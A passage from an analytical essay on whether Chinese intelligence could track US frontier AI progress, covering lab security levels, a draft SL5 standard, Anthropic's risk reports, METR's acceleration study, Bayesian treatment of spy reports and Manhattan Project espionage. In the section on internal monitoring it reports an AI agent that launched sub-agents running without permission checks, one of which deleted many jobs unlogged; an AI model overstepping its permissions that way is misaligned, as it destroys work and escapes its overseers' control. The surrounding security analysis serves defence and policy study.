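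These levels are based on expert judgement. Twenty people took part in the study, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by written submission. RAND interviewed eight experts individually. Four participants worked in security engineering and four in security leadership, but only three had expertise in human intelligence and one in AI research. They rated each vector as feasible or not for each kind of attacker, and RAND converted the combined answers to a five-point scale.

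No one has tested whether a lab at ISL4 would keep out an OC4 operation. The workshop took place before the AI-assisted break-ins of late 2025 and 2026, so the ratings may understate what a small team can do now. RAND's attacker levels are based on people and money, which become less reliable measures of capability when AI agents can do part of a hacking team's work.

Participants disagreed most about the expensive measures. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing or shielding against electronic emissions was worth the cost, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against state attackers. The intelligence specialists probably know more about how states spy, but people who have worked in secure facilities may also be quicker to recommend such measures.

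### Two terabytes and one kilobyte

A frontier model's two terabytes of weights are two billion times the size of the thousand bytes that Dean counts as a serious leak of insights. Dean's forecast mistakenly gives the difference as "around a million times", which understates Dean's point that insights are much harder to protect than weights.

The ratio matters because one of the best ways to protect weights is to limit how fast data can leave the place where a lab stores them. The next table shows how long each theft would take under three limits, if the thief could use the whole connection unnoticed.

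| Limit on outgoing data | Time to remove 2 terabytes | Time to remove 1 kilobyte |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes per second | 5.6 hours | One hundred-thousandth of a second |
| 400 kilobytes per second | 58 days | One four-hundredth of a second |
| 1 kilobyte per second | 63 years | 1 second |

Under the middle limit, stealing the weights would take about two months, the period in Dean's definition. To delay the theft of the kilobyte of insights by a month, a lab would have to limit output to one byte every 43 minutes. At that rate nobody could read the system's results, so nobody could work on it.

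*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending labs against the most capable states, relies on such limits. Labs would build the cap into the hardware, so that it would hold even if an intruder defeated every other defence and went unnoticed. The standard assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs the lab needs to take out. If that stops being true, the lab needs a different control.

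Those outputs include news of progress, because managers have to learn whether a training run worked and researchers have to see how the model performed in tests. Thiergart and colleagues suggest staying within the cap by combining results inside the protected area and sending out only the necessary information. That protects the weights very well, but a short summary of the latest test results is close to what a foreign analyst tracking the lab would most like to read.

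### Why news of progress is at least as hard to protect

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define insights as techniques and know-how, so their framework does not cover facts such as the finish date of a training run. But such facts look harder to protect than insights on most of the framework's four properties.

Anyone who has used an unreleased model, even someone outside the lab, can report its progress in a single sentence. In April 2026, for example, a few contractors at outside data-labelling companies used Mythos Preview without authorisation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

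Such facts also appear in more places, including budgets, calendars, hiring plans and product schedules, and outsiders can infer some of them from new data centres or job advertisements. Dividing information among teams also protects these facts less, because a lab can divide a training method so that no one knows all of it, but can't do the same with the fact that the method worked.

Companies also publish this kind of news themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a safety report that it had a stronger model it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

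Defenders have two advantages. News about a project goes out of date within months, so a spy needs continuing access to follow it, whereas one theft of a good training method might be useful for years. A lab can also keep its leaders' intentions within a very small group, so they are probably easier to protect than most insights, though a model's abilities and training results are harder to keep secret.

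### Estimates from 2024 and 2025

Dean estimated that in December 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic protected their weights at about level 2 and that Google might be at level 3. About 1,000 employees at a leading lab could work with the weights, and Dean thought weak protection against insiders kept OpenAI and Anthropic from a higher level. Security for insights was much worse, and Dean thought a relatively amateur attempt could steal important ones.

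Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the group behind the draft SL5 standard, gave a slightly better estimate in *Security*, a May 2025 talk (Thiergart, 2025). Thiergart thought most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. The most advanced might be starting on some SL4 measures, but others were far behind. Thiergart noted that the labs did not publish their levels and that this was a personal estimate.

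Neither estimate describes the labs as they are now. Dean expected the leading companies to reach level 3 security for model weights during 2026, once they had stronger reasons to, mainly by restricting the fast internet connections out of their data centres. Anthropic has since limited outgoing data, which suggests this part of the forecast was roughly right for at least one lab.

### What Anthropic says it can stop

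Anthropic calls its current protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a level in the company's own system that is not equivalent to RAND's SL3. Anthropic first applied these protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). They cover both misuse of a model and theft of its weights.

Anthropic had narrowed the promise earlier that month by changing a footnote in its policy. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but after the change it excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. The policy counts insiders as sophisticated if they have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. RAND's OC3 includes such insiders, for example a senior researcher who turns against the company. Anthropic's standard therefore falls short of SL3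 on insiders, even if its protection against outside criminals is good enough.

The standard covers state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, but not states that develop new attacks for a particular target. China would presumably develop such attacks if it badly wanted a lab's secrets.

Anthropic confirmed these limits in a risk report published in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's commentary on the document, the protections aim to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the higher standard of protecting against them.

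Anthropic's admission about its own defences is believable, since a company has little reason to understate its security to customers and investors. Its claim about the other labs is weaker evidence, because it cannot inspect their defences and benefits if no other lab looks more secure. Still, the claim is consistent with the outside estimates, none of which placed any lab fully at SL4.

The report lists ten controls on Anthropic's weights. They include limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, lists of permitted software, physical security keys and hourly identity checks for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten from the public version and did not say which six, so outsiders cannot judge how well the controls work.

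Another part of the report shows how incomplete internal monitoring can be. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's use of AI, and the agent started other agents that ran without the usual permission checks. One of these deleted many jobs, and the company discovered the problem only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. An insider who used an agent to read files there might have left even less to notice.

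Anthropic expects defending model weights to become harder. It is adding computing sites whose operators have uneven security, and AI is improving attackers' skills faster than companies are improving their defences. Stealing weights also becomes more attractive as labs make distillation and anonymous access more difficult.

### Promises that would cover states

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, lists recommendations for all developers separately from the company's own plans. It recommends that developers have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. Security should be strong enough that even a group backed by a leading state would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights.

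Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations by itself, because competitors with weaker protections might then set the pace of AI development. It had already said in February 2026 that some of the strongest safeguards it once envisioned, such as protecting its models against misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. Its own plan for the same stage of AI research includes ambitious security projects, close monitoring of internal development and published risk reports, but no specific RAND security level.

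Anthropic wrote in its safety roadmap of 19 October 2026 that it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security, including networks cut off from the outside, to find out how much these measures would slow work down. It had not built the matching physical protections. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some trained models in isolated environments soon.

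Anthropic thinks its AI systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, months before its 1 July 2027 target for completing a broad hardening of its internal systems. Even by then, it expects to achieve only a "strong majority" of the planned improvements. For now, it describes its model weights as "highly protected against most attackers' attempts".

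In late 2026, the better-defended labs probably protect their weights at about SL3 against outsiders and somewhat below that against trusted insiders, and their insights at around ISL2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many frontier developers may already have the measures for ISL1 and ISL2, and the restricted work areas at OpenAI and Meta resemble parts of ISL3. China can attack at OC4 routinely and at OC5 when it chooses. The access step of Delaney's argument is therefore well supported for insights, and better supported for news of progress, which none of Anthropic's security promises specifically covers.

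A lab's security level describes which attacks the lab could probably stop. A low level does not show that China has obtained the lab's secrets, because an intelligence service may still lack a suitable source, choose another target or lose its access early.

### A standard for stopping the most capable states

Labs that want to stop an OC5 operation do not yet have a finished standard to follow. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published version 0.1 of such a standard in March 2026. About 100 people take part in its technical work, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief among its contributors, but this does not mean they or their companies endorse the text.

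The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues therefore start with the measures that take years to prepare.

The draft starts with buildings, and would put everything with a network path to protected information in rooms modelled on the US government's facilities for highly classified material. These have continuous barriers in the walls, floor and ceiling, shielding against electronic emissions, and generally no windows. Staff would enter through double-door entrances and could not bring in wireless devices. Two people with the highest clearance would always have to be present.

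The network inside those rooms would not connect to the outside world. The weights would sit in a smaller "weight enclave" within it, which would run only tested and approved software. Each enclave would have to fit in one facility. To move out more data than the cap allowed, a lab would have to carry it on encrypted physical storage. Many frontier training runs could become impractical if they needed several distant data centres to constantly exchange large amounts of data, and the draft lists this as an open question.

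Secure AI chips also have a long lead time. Such a chip would decrypt data only when computing with it, and would protect the data even from the host computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer some of this, but they depend on a separate processor for part of the protection, and commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attack. Manufacturers have to build in these features before they finalise a chip, so a lab cannot add them to hardware it has already bought.

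Staff vetting may be the hardest part for companies to do on their own. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at the top. A company can send candidates a questionnaire modelled on the government's and interview people who know them, but it cannot search classified files for their foreign contacts. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart also said that government clearances take too long for the industry and that many of the labs' technical staff, some perhaps irreplaceable, are not US citizens.

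Dean forecast that, even with a top-priority government effort, moving from level 3 to level 5 would take about 12 months for weights, and that level 5 for insights would not come before 2028. The Task Force's six months would be realistic only if the buildings, chips and vetted staff already existed.

Other organisations are working on parts of the problem. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft that analyses threats to AI data centres and makes basic recommendations. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls for a standard that starts with current best practice and adds protection against states in later phases. It also says important defences remain underfunded, including ways to stop chips leaking information through their physical behaviour. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for SL5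 facilities that run finished models, using hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. This could protect a trained model in use, but the researchers building its successor would need separate protection.

The SL5 draft is written mainly for a lab close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's estimate is early 2027. If either company is right and the Task Force's schedule holds, a lab could have automated researchers a year or more before it reaches SL5.

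SL5 would make both tracking and theft harder. An intruder in a lab's email could no longer follow a project if staff planned and discussed it only inside the isolated network. But the only assets the draft lists for protection are models, the research and software that could help a rival build similar ones, and the data going in and out. A lab could protect all of these while its executives discussed the launch schedule by ordinary email. Staff with sensitive access would have to report foreign contacts and travel, but they would still leave work knowing how the latest training run had gone.

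## Turning collected secrets into an estimate of US progress

China's leaders would want to know how advanced the leading American lab is and how fast it is progressing. Their analysts have to estimate this from many separate facts, such as a source's report that the latest training run went well, and they can get it wrong even if every source is honest.

Chinese analysts have to decide which reports to believe, ideally by comparing each one with evidence the source could not have influenced. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that escape human control, says serious monitoring of AI needs several kinds of intelligence because public sources are not enough. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests looking for secret projects through financial records of chip rentals and hiring, and through interviews with people close to the researchers.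 *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which deals with chips that could enforce a treaty, proposes watching for AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour. China could use the same signs to check a report from inside a lab. For example, a claim that a lab had abandoned its largest training run would look doubtful if the lab kept renting more chips.

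Interpreting the material also takes technical expertise. An analyst might read in a stolen message that a new model gained ten points on an internal index, but this means little without knowing which tests the index combines. The MSS could ask engineers at Chinese AI companies for help, but each engineer consulted learns something about what the MSS has collected, which puts the source at greater risk. The United States has a similar need for expertise. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that any US government AI project devote significant intelligence resources to assessing China's progress, partly because Western observers have tended to overestimate it.

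An estimate of US progress also has to cover several labs. Suppose the MSS has a 60 per cent chance of having a well-placed source at each of three leading labs, independently of the others. It would have a 94 per cent chance of covering at least one lab, but only a 22 per cent chance of covering all three. One source is enough for China to learn that a particular lab has automated its research, but China needs good information about every American lab to be confident that none has.

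Finally, the estimate has to reach leaders while it is still accurate. If collecting, translating, checking and approving a report takes three months, leaders read about the lab as it was three months earlier, and that delay matters more when research is moving faster.

### What outsiders found inside Anthropic

A recent study done with Anthropic's permission gives some idea of how hard the analysis would be. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on staff and computing power, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. No publicly known spy has had comparable access to a frontier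 lab.

METR relied partly on an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. METR's main estimate was therefore that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica notes that including other labs' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

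Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A spy with the original files would see that evidence, but might still struggle to interpret it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it too. METR could ask employees what a figure meant, whereas a foreign analyst would have to ask through a source, if they had one.

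Chinese readers could learn the result from public sources. METR published it on 5 November, and a week later the news site 凤凰网 explained the figures in Chinese, including the redactions and the fact that the 80 per cent was a guess.

Even so, experts drew very different conclusions from the same findings. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) surveys their reactions: the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and many others remain sceptical. Chinese leaders might get similarly conflicting advice from their own experts.

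### Arnold's four objections

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China are likely to misjudge each other's progress. He makes four objections to the idea that MAIM can rely on mutual observation.

**Computing power is a poor proxy for AI progress.** States can count chips and data centres, but Arnold thinks new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data could matter just as much, and cites the surprise over DeepSeek's R1. Evidence from Anthropic supports him, since METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. A foreign government that only counted Anthropic's chips would have missed it. This is a strong objection to tracking by satellite, but a weaker one to tracking through employees and stolen messages, which can reveal methods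 and results.

**Progress may come in bursts.** A lab might make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals understand what has happened. Delaney grants that a jump could catch China unawares but thinks it would be surprising, given how steady progress has been. Anthropic's acceleration was gradual enough to notice, but outsiders were slow to measure it. It began around October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a system card published almost a year later. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace, though the internal models ruled out that reading.

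**The work is spread over many sites.** Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, many with several worksites. But Scher and Thiergart expect the largest training runs to stay in a few large data centres unless a treaty forbids them, since only a lab that wants to hide a run has much reason to split it up. Results from different sites also reach the same managers, so a source near those managers may not need to know where the chips are. The number of labs is probably a bigger obstacle than the number of sites. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because Western labs are less secure and open societies are easier to spy on.

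**Spying can cause escalation.** An intelligence service that watches a lab's progress can look just like one that is stealing its methods, and the victim may respond to either with more secrecy or retaliation. So far the response has been limited. In April 2026, Mahmood described to Congress a state-backed Chinese campaign to steal American AI and urged countermeasures. The next month, the two countries' leaders met in Beijing and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. American sanctions and prosecutions over AI theft have continued alongside diplomacy. This calm is weak evidence of how the US would respond in a crisis, because the stakes would be higher if it discovered a Chinese agent in a lab that had just automated its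 research. The more immediate danger for China's tracking is that each discovered spy makes the labs more secretive.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM. That may be a good defence of their policy, but it does not show that China can track US progress well enough to avoid mistakes.

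### Developers do not know either

Better access would not solve every problem, because developers themselves may not know some of the answers yet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, points out that developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives finding software vulnerabilities as an example. Training a model to write better code may also unintentionally improve its ability to do AI research. Developers can then extend a finished model's abilities through further training or with software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.

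A foreign government that steals developers' forecasts therefore gets uncertain guesses, which it has to interpret from a distance. Even the opinions of a developer's staff about the present may be weak evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had found that people's confidence in their answers to such questions does not match how often they are right.

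Three months later, Anthropic's next public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR read. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. A spy who stole the private report would not have learned from it whether the speed-up exceeded twofold, because Anthropic did not know.

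Developers' opinions are still worth collecting because stolen forecasts can help a foreign service predict companies' decisions better than they help it predict the models. Executives act on what they believe, even when they are wrong. If a board expects its models to take over most research next spring, it may order chips, restrict access to results or call the White House.

MIRI also warns of "salami slicing", in which a lab moves towards a forbidden activity in steps too small to justify a response. Automated research has grown in roughly this way, though not as a deliberate tactic. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. There was no single day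 in those five months when a rival clearly should have raised the alarm.

Even people with access can disagree about whether a lab has crossed a threshold it set for itself. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that neither country is likely to have intelligence that can pinpoint such a moment, because AI has no equivalent of the radioactive traces that revealed the first Soviet atomic test. It predicts that superintelligence will be recognized late and gradually.

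### How much time there would be

A late warning might still be useful if AI progress after full automation were slow enough. Some critics of MAIM fear that automated researchers could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, which they think would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt the project. Delaney likewise expects that a takeoff lasting months to years would leave China time to notice and respond.

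The evidence from 2026 mostly supports months over days, but it also suggests that the process could start soon. Chan and colleagues discuss a measure, r, that compares the growth of the AI research workforce with the rising difficulty of finding improvements. After full automation, progress speeds up if r is above one and fades if it is below one. Historical data from three areas of AI research gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

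Several things could slow this down. Experiments need computing power, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues say the evidence is mixed and there is substantial uncertainty about r. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

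Forecasters have quickly shortened their timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's findings influenced the group more than any other evidence. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of the speed-up it now infers below 4 per cent. A Chinese analyst who relied on the best public forecasts in August would have been badly out of date by November.

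The rival would have to confirm the automation, decide what to do and respond within those "months to years." Suppose Chinese analysts take four months to confirm that the lab has automated its research and another two to convince the leadership. If superintelligence follows full automation after 12 months, six months remain for a response, and if it follows after six months, none remain. Research would also be accelerating while officials deliberated. At ten times today's pace, a three-month-old report would miss progress that now takes two and a half years.

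### An uncertain alarm

Analysts rarely receive proof that something has happened, only reports that make it more or less likely. An example shows how much one report should change their minds. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an American lab has fully automated its research. A source at the lab would report full automation 80 per cent of the time if it had happened and 20 per cent of the time if it had not. The source now reports that it has happened.

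Call the analyst's starting probability p, the source's reporting rate in true cases s and the rate in false cases f. The probability after the report is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f) = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 31%.

The analyst should still think that the lab has probably not automated its research. The report is more likely to be false than true because, before it arrived, the odds were nine to one against automation. If a second, independent source with the same reliability makes the same report, the probability rises from 31 to 64 per cent. If the second source instead denies it, the probability returns to 10 per cent.

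But two sources at the same company often talk to the same people. If both repeat the same rumour, the second report adds no information and the probability stays at 31 per cent. If there is an even chance that the second source is only repeating the first, the probability rises to 40 per cent. An analyst who mistakenly treated the sources as independent would tell leaders that automation was more likely than not.

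The starting probability matters as much as the report. An analyst who began at 1 per cent would reach only 4 per cent after one report, while one who began at 30 per cent would reach 63 per cent after the same report. Public forecasts such as the November update can therefore change how alarming a secret report looks.

A false positive is an alarm about something that has not happened, and a false negative is a failure to raise an alarm about something that has. The next table assumes two independent sources and shows how often each error would occur in 1,000 situations like this one, 100 of which involve a lab that has automated its research.

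| Rule for raising the alarm | Correct alarms | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first source reports it | 80 | 20 | 180 |
| Both sources report it | 64 | 36 | 36 |
| Either source reports it | 96 | 4 | 324 |

Requiring both reports removes four-fifths of the false alarms but nearly doubles the number of missed cases. China needs more or better sources to reduce both kinds of error, because changing the rule alone cannot do it.

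After a false positive, China might sabotage a project that posed no threat, and the United States might retaliate. After a false negative, China might do nothing until the American lead was too large to challenge. A government that feared a false negative more would accept a looser rule. Arnold worries that this could produce a spiral in which each side considers striking early because it expects the other to do the same.

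### Honest errors, hype and deception

An honest source can give a false report. Chan and colleagues write that some research staff at leading companies now delegate all their coding to AI systems. One of these staff could sincerely say that AI does all the work, even though the company as a whole is far from full automation. Secrecy inside labs makes this mistake more likely, because people in one compartment cannot see how the others work.

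The figures that would correct such an impression are mostly held within the labs. Among these, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the number and length of experiments that AI agents run, the share of code they write, their error rates and the kinds of problems researchers give them. Someone with access to a company-wide dashboard of these figures could be a better source than a famous scientist.

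Companies may also exaggerate their progress, because investors and recruits like to hear that a lab is close to a breakthrough. A foreign analyst therefore has good reason to discount what executives say in public, but one who dismisses every such claim as marketing will probably miss real advances. Mowshowitz notes that people inside the labs had long warned that what they knew pointed to rapid progress, and that METR's staff were still surprised by how much acceleration they found.

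A government could deliberately deceive its rival. Arnold expects states to understate their progress, both to avoid sabotage and to win the race. The Modern War Institute essay adds that advanced AI could help with such deception, for example by inserting fake images into satellite feeds. Suppose the United States identified the source in the example and controlled what that person heard, so that the source reported automation in only 30 per cent of true cases. A report would then raise the analyst's probability only from 10 to 14 per cent. Silence would lower it to 9 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for the original source.

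A lab would struggle to keep deceiving an intelligence service that has several kinds of access. Thousands of employees use the lab's internal models, and the lab cannot give all of them a false account of what the models do. A secret decision by five executives is much easier to disguise. Deception also hampers the lab's own work, because its staff need accurate information.

### Which estimates would be good

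| Part of the technical state | Likely quality of China's estimate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Good | Telling what the chips are doing |
| Abilities of current internal models | Fairly good, with some delay | Turning test scores into practical abilities |
| Training plans | Fair while access lasts | Plans change |
| Methods | Uneven | Understanding fragments from separate teams |
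| Pace of progress | Rough | Choosing a measure and separating causes |
| Degree of automated research | Poor near a threshold | Gradual change and no agreed definition |
| Abilities of future models | Poor | Developers do not know them |
| Leaders' intentions | Poor without a source close to them | Few people know, and they may change their minds |

These ratings assume that China has at least some access to the lab in question. They are judgements based on the evidence above, because nobody outside the Chinese government can check its estimates against the facts.

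The estimates are most reliable where many people can observe the same thing and outsiders can check it against physical or public evidence. They are least reliable for the facts that would matter most in a crisis, including whether a lab has fully automated its research, which is Hendrycks and Khoja's warning line. China could know which lab had the strongest model and still be months wrong about when that lab crossed the line. Even an analyst with METR's access could only have told Chinese leaders that Anthropic's progress was between slightly faster and almost three times as fast as before.

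## Past cases of tracking a rival's secret technology

Historians can check Cold War intelligence estimates against the facts, because both sides have since opened many of their archives. Several cases resemble China's problem with American AI. In each, a state tried to find out how far a rival had got with a secret technology, and its leaders then had to decide what the answer meant.

### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

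The American-led Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. Ord (2022) and OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* describe what Soviet spies learned about the project. The first is a history of the bomb's development that draws lessons for AI, and the second is a US Department of Energy account.

| When | Source | What Moscow learned |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | John Cairncross, a British minister's private secretary | British physicists thought a uranium bomb was feasible |
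| March 1943 | Possibly Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British programme | Reactors could run on ordinary uranium and make plutonium for a bomb |
| Spring 1943 | An unidentified physicist | Summaries of 237 secret research papers |
| Late 1944 | Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos | A description of the implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium |
| 1945 | Fuchs and David Greenglass, an army machinist | Details of the bomb's design, including its explosive lenses |

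Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass all worked at the same time at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and none knew that the others were spying. Moscow could therefore use Hall's material as an independent check on Fuchs's.

American counterintelligence stopped several Soviet espionage attempts at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago. At Los Alamos, officers listened to telephone calls and read mail but caught no spies (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). The public learned of a fourth spy there, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019 (Gibson, 2025, *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*). Since a wartime spy's identity could stay out of public view for more than 70 years, the lack of a publicly known Chinese source in a frontier lab is weak evidence that there is none.

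By the summer of 1945, Soviet intelligence was tracking the US atomic bomb project closely. The National Security Archive's *Letter from the USSR People's Commissar for State Security* (1945), typed on 6 July and dated 10 July, told the secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria to expect the first test on 10 July. The Americans carried it out on 16 July. The letter described the bomb layer by layer and listed American stocks of uranium-235 and plutonium. Its main error was to put the expected force of the explosion at the equivalent of 5,000 tons of TNT, when the actual force was three or four times that.

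Tracking had been less reliable earlier. In a July 1943 memo, Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, expected the Americans to achieve a self-sustaining chain reaction soon, but they had already done so in Chicago the previous December. TIME's *Did Oppenheimer Really Help Moscow?* points out that Soviet intelligence would hardly have kept such news from Kurchatov.

Some information useful for tracking also helped the Soviets copy the project. Their physicists had considered only reactors with uranium mixed evenly through the material that slows down neutrons, and had calculated that these would need enriched uranium, which they could not make. In 1943 they learned that the Americans and British were working on reactors that used unenriched uranium. According to Ord, they almost immediately found the right arrangement, which was to place lumps of uranium in a lattice. A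 report that a rival lab has made a method work could help Chinese AI engineers in the same way, even if it didn't explain how.

Espionage saved the Soviet Union at least 12 to 18 months according to OSTI, and one to two years according to Ord. The historian David Holloway estimated that without it the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, instead of in 1949. These estimates are counterfactual judgements, and they depend on what else was slowing the Soviets down. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough uranium, and a stolen bomb design could not solve that problem.

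### How Stalin and Beria received the reports

The first reports went to Beria, who suspected that the British and Americans were luring the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end, according to Cook in *Radioactive Leak*. Holloway adds in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that Beria distrusted the Cambridge spies, who included Cairncross, because their information seemed too good. The German army was also approaching Moscow, so a weapon that might exist in three years was not urgent.

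Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, almost a year after the first report arrived. Officials had asked several scientists for advice without telling them about the intelligence, according to The New York Review of Books. Kurchatov saw the British report only that autumn, a year late, but he correctly recognised that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

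The project still grew slowly. In a letter to Beria, Kurchatov called its state "completely unsatisfactory" despite major improvements in 1943 and 1944. As late as May 1945, he and Beria asked Stalin for only about 400 more people for the main laboratory. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin made the project the state's highest priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, many of them mining uranium.

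Holloway believes Hiroshima shocked Stalin, even though Stalin already knew about the bomb. Holloway has seen no document showing that Soviet intelligence had learned of the plan to use it on Japan. Stalin had planned to attack Japanese forces on 10 August, and moved the attack forward by 48 hours only after Hiroshima, because he feared the war would end before the Soviet Union joined it. His spies had predicted the date of the bomb test to within a week, but he seems not to have foreseen what the Americans would do with the bomb or how much it would change his own position.

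Secrecy also made the intelligence harder to use. Kurchatov could not tell most of his scientists where his information came from, so many thought he had remarkable intuition, and they had to redo much of the work. If the Ministry of State Security asked Chinese AI engineers to interpret stolen notes, it would also have to choose between revealing the source and having them repeat much of the work.

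Beria never fully trusted the experts either. The United States had invited two Soviet observers to its nuclear tests in 1946, and one of them also watched the first Soviet test in 1949. Shortly after that test, Beria asked him whether the explosion had looked like the American ones.

### American estimates of the Soviet bomb

The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union when it was estimating when Stalin would get an atomic bomb. In October 1946 the Office of Reports and Estimates, the forerunner of the CIA's analysis branch, expected one between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest. Steury (2005) observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the estimates became more precise and less accurate. The office repeated the forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

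The analysts had some very good evidence. From late 1946, a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was making very pure calcium. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. The only use for so much pure calcium was in a nuclear program, to separate uranium metal from ore. Shipping papers showed the calcium going to a known uranium plant near Moscow, and wartime aerial photographs confirmed that the factory could produce it.

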